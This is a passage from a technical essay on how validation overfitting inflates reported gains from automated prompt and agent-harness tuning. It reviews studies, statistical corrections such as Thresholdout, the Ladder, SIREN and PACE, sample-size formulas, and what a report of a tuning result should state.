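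| How the gain is estimated | Extra program runs | Average error | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Validation set, with each gain shrunk by the formula | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 fresh examples | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh examples | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh examples | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

(The typical error is the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.)

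An audit that scores two instructions on 64 examples takes a tenth of the 1,280 runs that the search used, and it removed the average bias. A single audit was still off by about 6 points, and the average real gain in these runs was only 6.2. An audit of this size can therefore correct a claimed gain of 20 points, but it can't show whether a 4-point gain is real. Hu and Tang estimate that this would take a few hundred examples. If the loop already has 256 validation examples, a 64-example audit is less accurate than the loop's own figure, which has a typical error of 4.7 points.

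The main limit of the study is its scope. It covers short classification and arithmetic tasks, the largest proposer had 27 billion parameters, and the searches changed only instructions. Results on agent and coding tasks vary between runs, and this noise would probably make the inflation worse. The models in this study also varied somewhat between runs. In the worst pair of GSM8K runs, the same seed instruction got a different mark on almost 10% of the questions.

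### Many changed answers behind a small gain

Prompts edited for commercial models also gain more on validation than on test. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Chinmoy Mitra and Tarek Mahmud had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini over at most three rounds. The gains mentioned earlier, 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test, are averages over 17 edited prompts from five benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the two gains were almost equal (2.9 and 2.6). On the other four benchmarks, they averaged 15.0 and 8.9.

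Picking the best of several candidates probably explains little of this gap. Eight of the 17 runs returned the last prompt that GPT-5 wrote, whatever its validation score. According to the paper's run-by-run results, those eight gained 7.8 points on validation and 3.4 on test. The gap was smaller in the nine runs that chose the prompt with the best validation score, which gained 8.0 and 6.7. The validation feedback that GPT-5 received from the second round on may explain more of the gap. The validation sets had only 14 to 32 questions, so much of the gap could also be due to chance.

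Mitra and Mahmud focused mainly on which answers changed. They counted the questions that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and called the total churn. On 49 test questions about hearsay in American law, the new prompt for GPT-4o mini fixed eight answers and broke nine. The new prompt for GPT-4.1 mini fixed seven and broke six, although its validation accuracy had risen from 76% to 96%. In five of the nine combinations of benchmark and model, churn was at least five times the net change.

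A small test set is much less informative when two prompts disagree on many questions. If they disagree on 17 of 49, the paired standard error of the gain is 8.4 points, so a real improvement of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Some gains were still clear. On IFBench, the new prompt for GPT-4.1 mini fixed 12 answers and broke two, and on the privacy benchmark PUPA it fixed ten and broke none. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least this favourable would occur less than 1% of the time in each case.

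The paper also tests what happens when test questions leak to the proposer. With 64 hearsay questions held out, two rounds of rewriting raised accuracy on them from 68.8% to 73.4%, a gain of three questions. When GPT-5 received the same 64 questions as feedback, accuracy rose to 95.3%, a gain of 17 questions.

Mitra and Mahmud ran each combination only once, on test sets of between 30 and 66 questions. On the 30 competition maths problems, each answer is worth 3.3 points, and one unchanged prompt got four right on its first run and three on its second. The individual results are therefore weak evidence, and the averages are only somewhat stronger.

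A search can also fail to find a better prompt. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tuned prompts for GPT-4o mini on six datasets. They used half of the tuning examples to find failures and the other half to choose a prompt, then scored the chosen prompt on 200 separate questions per dataset. Average accuracy was 74.1%, 74.3% and 74.0% with 100, 200 and 300 tuning examples, compared with 74.5% for their hand-written starting prompts.

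### Prompts that work only on the kind of question they came from

Held-out examples normally come from the same dataset as the tuning examples, so a good held-out score doesn't guarantee good performance on other kinds of question. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, then tested them on versions with five and seven. One of the optimisers they tested was TextGrad, which belongs to the family of methods Melcer and colleagues examined.

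On 100 held-out puzzles of the original size, TextGrad's prompts raised accuracy from the starting prompt's 91.0% to 92.2% on one type of puzzle and from 84.5% to 89.8% on the other. On the seven-object versions, average accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8% over the 12 steps of tuning, while the prompt grew from 41 tokens to 351. Fu and colleagues blame the drop on rules that fit only a few training examples. In a counting task, for example, the prompt picked up an instruction to treat tomatoes as vegetables.

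TextReg, their remedy, discards criticism that is too closely tied to particular examples. If a rewrite makes the prompt more than 20% longer or its rules narrower, TextReg asks for a shorter or more general version next time. The final prompts had about 160 tokens and scored 47.0% on the seven-object puzzles, but they scored about two points lower than TextGrad's on the original puzzles. Prompt length can't fully explain the results, because a third method, REVOLVE, ended with even shorter prompts (131 tokens) and scored 43.9%.

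The comparison also changes the model, though. Fu and colleagues tuned the prompts with Qwen2.5-7B and ran the seven-object puzzles on other models. In a separate check, they both tuned and tested on Llama 3 8B. TextGrad's prompts then scored 47.6% on one of the seven-object tasks, compared with 38.0% when tuned with Qwen, and TextReg's lead shrank from 10.3 points to 3.2. A good part of the loss on that task came from moving the prompt to another model, which developers also do when they upgrade.

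### Agent harnesses

An agent's harness is the code around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and checks. Several recent methods improve the harness automatically by having an agent read the logs of earlier attempts, edit the harness, score the new version on a benchmark and repeat. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that these methods get many attempts at the same tasks that researchers use to report the result. They asked how much of the gain came from a better harness and how much from the extra attempts.

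The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal, and three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini). Every method got five attempts per task. The results below are averages over the three models when the benchmark's own tests were available as feedback.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 67.6% |
| Evolved harness, one attempt | 69.7% |
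| Evolving the harness, at least one of five attempts succeeds | 79.0% |
| Original harness, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds | 82.0% |
| Original harness, five attempts that each build on the last | 87.1% |

Five attempts with the unchanged harness scored slightly higher than the evolved harness in the third row, so the 11-point gap between the first and third rows doesn't show that evolving the harness helped. On a single attempt, the evolved harness solved about two more tasks out of 89 than the original, and the search had selected it on those same tasks. Without the benchmark's tests as feedback, the evolved harness was no better than the original on average (67.4% against 68.2%), and with GPT-5.4 it was 5.6 points worse. Wang and colleagues also found that the evolved harnesses carried over poorly to held-out tasks.

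The result was different for long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to work out, adapting the harness to each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% for the same budget. On EdgeBench, another set of games, the advantage was 11%. The researchers suggest that games suit the method because they leave more room for improvement and give detailed feedback throughout.

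### Why image classifiers and Kaggle entries held up

Researchers in other parts of machine learning have reused test sets for years, apparently with little harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that people had been tuning models on for almost a decade. They collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of published models on them.

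Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes. Sampling error, at about one point either way, was too small to explain the drops. The other two were that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images and that the new images were a little harder.

The models' ages separate the last two explanations. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have made their scores fall further, but they fell less. On CIFAR-10, a 2018-era leader went from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a standard older network went from 93.5% to 85.2%. The relationship between old and new scores was close to linear, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones (1.1 on ImageNet). The ranking of the models hardly changed.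 The researchers concluded that the new images were harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by including only the easiest images they had collected.

A drop on new data therefore does not prove overfitting, which is another reason to compare gains over the seed instead of raw scores.

In a large 2019 study, Roelofs and colleagues compared the public rankings of Kaggle contests with the private rankings that decide them. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the public ranking was a remarkably good guide to the private one, even with thousands of teams competing. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* says the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reviews six contests in which entrants repeatedly used one validation set to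 choose features and settings, also without substantial overfitting. It suggests that the public ranking helped, because a drop there warned entrants that they were overfitting their own validation data.

Test set size explains most of the contrast with prompt tuning. CIFAR-10's original test set has 10,000 images. If 1,000 models all had a true accuracy of 93%, the highest score among them would be less than one point too high. If 80 prompts all had a true accuracy of 70% and were scored on 16 validation examples, the highest score would be about 28 points too high, or 18 if the prompts' errors had the correlation of 0.6 used earlier. Hu and Tang's loops scored about that many prompts, and their inflation was 13 to 20 points.

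Candidates in prompt tuning also differ less from one another than the models in the ImageNet comparison, which ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy. A few tenths of a point of luck can't reorder models that far apart, but the order did change near the top, where the models were almost equal. The model in first place on the old images came third on the new ones, and the fourth came first. After its first good rewrite, a prompt optimiser mostly chooses among candidates as close together as those top models. On Banking77, for example, the true accuracies of the rewrites that Qwen3.5-4B produced in the same round typically differed by about one point.

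Finally, optimisers try more candidates per validation example. The table gives this ratio, using Blum and Hardt's figures for the photo contest.

| Search | Validation examples | Candidates scored | Candidates per example | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA on TREC, 2,250 program runs | 16 | 91 | 5.7 | 26.5 points |
| GEPA on TREC, 2,250 program runs | 64 | 32 | 0.5 | 6.2 points |
| GEPA on TREC, 2,250 program runs | 256 | 9 | 0.04 | −1.9 points |
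| Rewriting loops, average of four settings | 16 | up to 80 | 5 | 13.6 points |
| Rewriting loops, average of four settings | 256 | up to 80 | 0.3 | 1.7 points |
| Kaggle contest on photo quality | 3,600 | about 1,800 | 0.5 | none detected |

The ratio of candidates to examples doesn't fully explain the size of the inflation, because it was about one to two both for GEPA with 64 examples and for the photo contest. The contest had 56 times as many examples, so each score was about 7.5 times as precise. The entrants may also have ignored small changes in their public scores, as Blum and Hardt suggest, whereas GEPA acts on every mark.

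## Selecting and reporting without fooling oneself

A developer can estimate how much tuning improved a program by running the seed and the winner once each on test examples that the search never used, as in Hu and Tang's audit. Detecting a smaller gain takes more examples.

### How large the test set has to be

Both programs answer the same questions, so the measured gain has a paired standard error of √(*v*/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions and *v* is the variance of the difference in score on one question (*q* − Δ² in the earlier notation).

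A gain is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain were exactly that large, the measured gain would fall short half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because a normal draw lands more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time. The true gain *d* must therefore be 2.80 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives

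$$n = \frac{7.85\,v}{d^2}$$

With *v* = 0.10, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 310 examples, and a 2-point gain about 2,000. The table gives the number of examples needed at three levels of disagreement between the programs.

| Questions on which the programs disagree | 2-point gain | 5-point gain | 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 310 | 70 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 620 | 150 |
| 30% | 5,880 | 930 | 230 |

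Before collecting a test set, a developer can estimate how often the seed and winning programs will get different marks by counting the questions in the validation log on which their marks differ.

The formula also gives the smallest gain that an existing test set can reliably detect. With *v* = 0.10, that gain is 8.9 points for 100 examples and 12.5 points for 50. In the earlier example, with 14 wins and 6 losses on 100 questions, the developer would have needed about 240 questions for an 80% chance of confirming a true 8-point gain.

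Scoring two programs on 310 test examples takes 620 program runs, fewer than the roughly 1,000 in a light GEPA run with 50 validation examples. Labelling the test examples takes more effort, since they come on top of the 300 or more that DSPy's developers recommend for training and validation. Someone with only 300 in total can use cross-validation or accept a less precise answer. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the winner is no better than the seed. If the measured gain is 3 points, give or take 4, the winner is still more likely to be the better program.

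### Whether to keep a fourth set for the final choice

GEPA uses validation scores both to guide the search and to pick the winner, so one proposal is to add a fourth set, kept out of the search and used only to choose among the leading candidates.

DSPy's developers don't recommend holding back examples for the final choice, either in their general guide or in the messages in DSPy's GEPA code. The two sources give different advice on how many examples to put into validation.

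The blog post *GEPA is Better Than You Think* argues for the fourth set. Its author had tuned a small Qwen model on graduate-level science questions, and the validation score rose from about 48% to almost 80% while the test score stayed the same. The author then tried four sets on AIME, a mathematics competition, using GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort. The 45 training, 45 validation and 30 final-choice problems came from 2022 to 2025, and the 30 test problems came from 2026. Seven programs, including the seed, had the best validation score, alone or tied, at some point in the search. The table shows how many problems each got right.

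| Candidate | Validation (of 45) | Final choice (of 30) | Test (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 27 | 19 | 22 |
| 1 | 30 | 21 | 26 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 21 |
| 13 | 30 | 21 | 23 |
| 21 | 30 | 17 | 22 |
| 42 | 30 | 17 | 20 |
| 49 | 33 | 20 | 23 |

GEPA would return candidate 49. Selecting on the fourth set would instead give candidate 1, which ties with candidate 13 but came earlier. Candidate 1 also did best on the test, although its lead over candidate 49 shrank from 3 problems to 1.2 when the author averaged five runs of each (23.4 against 22.2).

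The author also points out that the final-choice scores correlated strongly with the test scores (0.81), while the validation scores hardly did (0.16). With seven candidates, the 95% intervals for these correlations overlap a lot, running from about 0.15 to 0.97 and from −0.68 to 0.81. The comparison is also unfair to the validation set. These seven programs are in the table because they had high validation scores, and five of them have the same score, so the validation scores varied too little to show much correlation.

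The choice between candidates 1 and 49 depended on one problem in the fourth set. If the author had added the two sets of scores, candidate 49 would have won 53 to 51.

In a second experiment, the author moved the 30 final-choice problems into the validation set and ran GEPA again. The two top candidates the author tested solved 21.0 and 21.4 test problems on average, and the seed solved 21.0. This is some evidence against the larger validation set, but the author ran only one search for each design, and the second may have found worse prompts by chance. Candidate 1's score ranged from 22 to 26 over five runs, a wider range than the difference between the two designs.

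A fourth set uses up examples, which matters when they are scarce. Suppose two candidates disagree on 20% of questions and one is truly 5 points better. Thirty fresh examples would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, and 75 would do so about 84% of the time. If the candidates don't depend on the scores, as in random search, it is better to merge the fourth set into the validation set. A fourth set is easier to justify with GEPA, particularly when the validation set is small and the search is long. The developer still needs a test set, because the winner's score on the fourth set is again the best of several.

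*ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses resampling to try to make the final choice more reliable without extra examples. Its optimiser draws 20 random resamples, with replacement, from a 30-example validation set and picks the candidate that scores best on the most resamples, with ties going to the shorter prompt. Across seven benchmarks with 500 test examples each, ESPO averaged 74.7%, compared with 70.9% for GEPA, but it also generates candidates differently, so resampling may not explain the whole gap. Adding more varied candidates without the resampling step lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

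Resampling can favour a candidate whose lead is spread over many questions. It can't detect that the 30 questions were an unlucky draw, because every resample comes from the same 30. The paper's error bound shrinks as the number of resamples grows, as if resampling added data. One step in the bound's derivation also assumes that the truly best candidate already wins more than half of the resamples.

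### Methods for reusing a held-out set

Statisticians have designed ways to consult the same held-out examples many times without fitting them. They all work by limiting what the answers reveal.

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, which checks results from a training set against a held-out set. To use it for prompt tuning, the developer sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget, then submits candidates one at a time. For each candidate, the algorithm does the following:

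1. It calculates the candidate's accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It adds a little random noise to the threshold and compares the gap between the two accuracies with it.
3. If the gap is smaller than the threshold, it returns the training accuracy, so the developer learns only that the two figures roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out accuracy with some noise added and reduces the budget by one.
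5. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any single record. If no example has much effect on the answers, the answers reveal little about particular examples, so a search guided by them can't fit those examples closely.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy, even if each candidate depends on all the earlier answers. The required number of held-out examples grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, but it also grows with the budget, and the constants are very large. For 30 candidates, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.2 million examples.

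They didn't intend anyone to use those constants directly, and their own experiment used 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples with looser settings. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label unrelated to any of them. An analyst checked each attribute on the held-out set, chose the 500 that correlated best with the labels in the training set, and combined them into a classifier. The classifier then scored 63% on the ordinary held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the true one. When 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the labels, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

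A 4-point threshold would be useless with the small sets common in prompt tuning. If a program is right 70% of the time, chance alone makes its scores on two separate sets of 50 examples differ by more than 4 points about two thirds of the time, so the budget would soon run out. Using training examples as demonstrations would widen the gap further.

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) make the same objection in *The Generic Holdout* for any search in which many proposals overfit. In their method, the analyst learns only whether each candidate passes or fails on the held-out set, and stops after the first pass or the first few. Until something passes, every answer is "fail", so the analyst would have proposed the same candidates in the same order without a held-out set. Those candidates are in effect fixed in advance, so the milder bound for fixed candidates applies.

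A pass/fail test on the held-out set can work at realistic sizes. Suppose a candidate passes if it beats the seed by 10 points, and the two programs disagree on 20% of questions. With 175 examples, the chance that any of 30 candidates with no true gain passes is about 5%. However, a candidate with a true gain of exactly 10 points passes only half the time. A developer who also wants to measure the gain needs another small set, as Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend.

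### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which withholds scores that aren't clear improvements, works as follows:

1. It stores the best score so far.
2. It scores the new candidate on the held-out set.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than a fixed step, it stores the new score, rounded to the nearest step, and publishes it.
4. Otherwise it publishes the old score again.

With a step of 5 points, the published score can rise only about 20 times, however many candidates there are. This limits the number of different score histories a search could produce, which Blum and Hardt use to bound the error of the published best score: for *k* candidates, it is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

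Because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as many examples. By their theorem, 30 candidates need about 30,000 examples for the published score to be within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence. If the 30 candidates are fixed in advance, 400 examples are enough for the same guarantee by the earlier bound.

According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Restarting an optimiser with a new Ladder on the same examples is much like opening another account.

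Blum and Hardt offer a practical version with no step size to choose. It accepts a candidate if its gain over the stored program exceeds one paired standard error, which is roughly a test at the 15% level. They call it a heuristic because it ignores both the number of tests and the search's use of earlier answers. When they tried it on 4,000 labels against the majority-vote attack, the published score was off by no more than the best of that many random guesses would be. On the 1,785 submissions to the photo contest, it produced almost the same top ten as Kaggle's own ranking.

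On 50 validation examples with 20% disagreement, this rule accepts a candidate that is no better than the current program about 15% of the time, compared with 44% for a rule that accepts any higher score. But it also accepts a candidate with a true 4-point gain only about a third of the time, instead of two thirds. Hu and Tang found no benefit from three other stricter rules on 16 examples, probably because of the same trade-off.

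### SIREN: reporting on a shortlist

A score can describe one program, or it can describe the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying whatever the tuner returns. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that people who compare optimisers or tuning budgets usually want the second kind. Their method, SIREN, starts when tuning is over:

1. The researcher freezes a shortlist of the candidates that the tuner kept.
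2. The researcher takes a pool of labelled examples that the tuner never used and splits it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. SIREN scores every candidate on the scoring half and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A candidate with score *s* gets a weight proportional to exp(*s*/τ), where τ is a setting that is 1 in the main experiments.
4. SIREN multiplies each candidate's score on the held-out half by its weight and adds up the results.
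5. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the ten results.
6. A bootstrap then estimates the uncertainty. SIREN calculates how much each example contributed to the final figure, both through the held-out scores and through the weights. It multiplies these contributions by random numbers 2,000 times to see how far the figure could move. This doesn't require running the tuner again.

The tests of SIREN used the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. They covered eleven open models, two tuners (random search and DSPy) and four token budgets, or 44 settings for each combination of subject and tuner. The table shows the average distance, in points, between each of three ways of reporting and a common reference.

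| Subject and tuner | Best score on the whole pool | Choose on one half, score on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The best score was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. In 67 of the 176 settings, using it also led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, compared with nine settings for SIREN. Some of these settings were near ties. With GLM-4 on mathematics at the smallest budget, the default scored 25.5%, the reference for the tuned version was 25.4% and the best score was 25.7%.

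However, the reference is SIREN's own rule applied to 100,000 random splits of the same scores. SIREN's small errors therefore mainly show that ten splits give nearly the same result as 100,000.

With τ = 1, the weights also barely favour the better candidates. If three candidates had true accuracies of 30%, 35% and 40%, their weights would be 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, and SIREN's estimate would be 35.2%. A developer who deployed the best one would get 40%, but that figure would look 4.8 points too high compared with SIREN's estimate.

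The middle column helps separate the two effects. It reports the score of a winner chosen on one half and scored on the other, averaged over ten splits, so it has no winner's curse. The figures in the first column are only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. That difference is probably a fair estimate of the inflation, or slightly too high, because choosing on half the pool finds somewhat worse winners. The rest of the gap to the reference is mostly the real advantage of using the best candidate instead of a nearly even mixture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences from the reference can come from the choice of reporting rule as well as from error.

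The guarantee for SIREN's intervals treats the finished search and the shortlist as fixed, so the intervals don't show how much the result would change if someone ran the tuner again. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately for a finite pool, and it requires smooth weights. In a simulation with nearly tied candidates, nominal 95% intervals contained the truth 89.8% of the time when the method always picked the top scorer, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with smooth weights. The method also needs a fresh pool of examples. A developer who has one and plans to deploy a single program will learn more by scoring that program and the seed on it.

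### PACE: testing each change in sequence

An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of examples is fixed in advance. A developer who checks the result as the scores arrive, and stops as soon as it looks significant, will find too many false improvements. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates a fair coin and tests it after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests wrongly rejected fairness 16.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A sequential test, which stays valid however often the results are checked, did so 3.1% of the time.

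ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applies a sequential test to loops that rewrite their own prompts. It works like a series of bets on the candidate:

1. The test starts with a stake of 1.
2. It runs the current program and the candidate on the same validation example and skips the example if both are right or both are wrong.
3. If only the candidate is right, it multiplies the stake by 1.5. If only the current program is right, it multiplies the stake by 0.5.
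4. If the stake reaches 20, the loop accepts the candidate immediately.
5. If the examples run out first, the loop rejects it.

When the two programs are equally good, each bet is fair and the average stake stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20, so the false-acceptance rate is at most 5% for each candidate, whenever the test stops. Over a run of 30 useless candidates, that still allows up to 1.5 false acceptances on average. This bound also assumes that the candidate is independent of the examples, which isn't true when a loop keeps reusing one validation set. ZayxShawn acknowledges both limits.

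In the experiments, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters answered arithmetic and science questions, with 40 validation examples and 120 audit examples. In one set-up, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the seed, so that removing it brought a very large gain. A loop that kept any higher-scoring change accepted three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these brought no gain on the audit examples. PACE accepted only the real improvement. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points, with a standard deviation of 4 across runs, while the loop gained 54, with a standard deviation of 30. A paired test on a fixed number of examples did just as well as PACE, whose main advantage was that it stopped early and so needed fewer evaluations.

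The second set-up offered no large gain, and the models' answers were random. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted less than one change per run and stayed at the baseline. The audit counted a change as false if it didn't improve accuracy, so many of the simple rule's false changes were harmless. With the 3B model, all the changes it accepted were false, but accuracy didn't drop.

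PACE is much weaker at finding moderate gains. Even without a loss, the stake takes eight wins to reach 20, and each loss takes nearly two more wins to make up. On 40 examples, the candidate therefore needs at least eight more wins than losses, a gain of 20 points. In the earlier example, 14 wins and 6 losses bring the stake to only 4.6. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault, worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points and the simple rule recovered all 18.

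More examples don't always help, although ZayxShawn suggests them as a remedy. With these multipliers, the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63% of the disagreements. If the programs disagree on 20% of questions and the candidate is truly 4 points better, it wins only 60% of the disagreements, and PACE would accept it less than half the time even with unlimited examples. Smaller bets, such as multiplying by 1.2 and 0.8, would lower the required share to 55%, but the stake would then need 17 straight wins to reach 20. PACE is therefore better suited to an unattended loop of hundreds of rounds, where useless changes pile up, than to a short search for modest gains.

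### What a report should state

The table lists what a reader needs in order to judge a reported gain, with an invented support bot as the example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Size of each set and how the developer divided them | 60 training, 240 validation and 400 test examples, divided by customer |
| Number of candidates scored on the validation set | 110 across five tuning runs |
| Metric and its error rate, checked by hand | A language-model judge. In 100 graded test outputs per program, it misjudged 8 from the seed and 10 from the winner |
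| Seed and winner on the same test examples | 72% and 78%, with 52 answers fixed and 28 broken |
| Interval for the gain | 6 points, 95% interval from 1.7 to 10.3 |
| Variation across repeated tuning runs | Gains of 6, 3.5, 7, 1 and 5 points, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.3 |

The number of candidates includes those from abandoned runs. It is easy to collect with GEPA because DSPy stores every candidate, its parents and its score on each validation example if the developer sets `track_stats=True`. The developer can also use this record to estimate how much of the winner's lead is real.

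GEPA also logs a validation Pareto frontier score, which doesn't belong in a report as the program's accuracy because it uses the best candidate for each question separately. In the earlier example with a seed and two children, for every question at least one of the three programs was right, so the frontier score was 100%, although the best single program scored 60%.

The interval describes the performance of one finished program, which a developer wants to know before deploying it, while the spread across runs shows what someone else can expect from the same optimiser. Liu and colleagues report test accuracy on 500 examples and the standard deviation over three extra tuning runs. GEPA's results varied by 0.5 to 2.4 points depending on the benchmark. On HotPotQA, ESPO led GEPA by 0.8 points, but the two methods' standard deviations were 1.4 and 1.8, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

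All five runs in the example use the same 400 test questions, so the spread of their scores doesn't show how much the results would vary with different questions. The developer also has to decide which program to deploy before seeing the test scores, for instance by choosing the one with the highest validation score. In the example, that program gained 6 points on the test. The program from another run gained 7, but switching to it after the test would turn the test set into a validation set.
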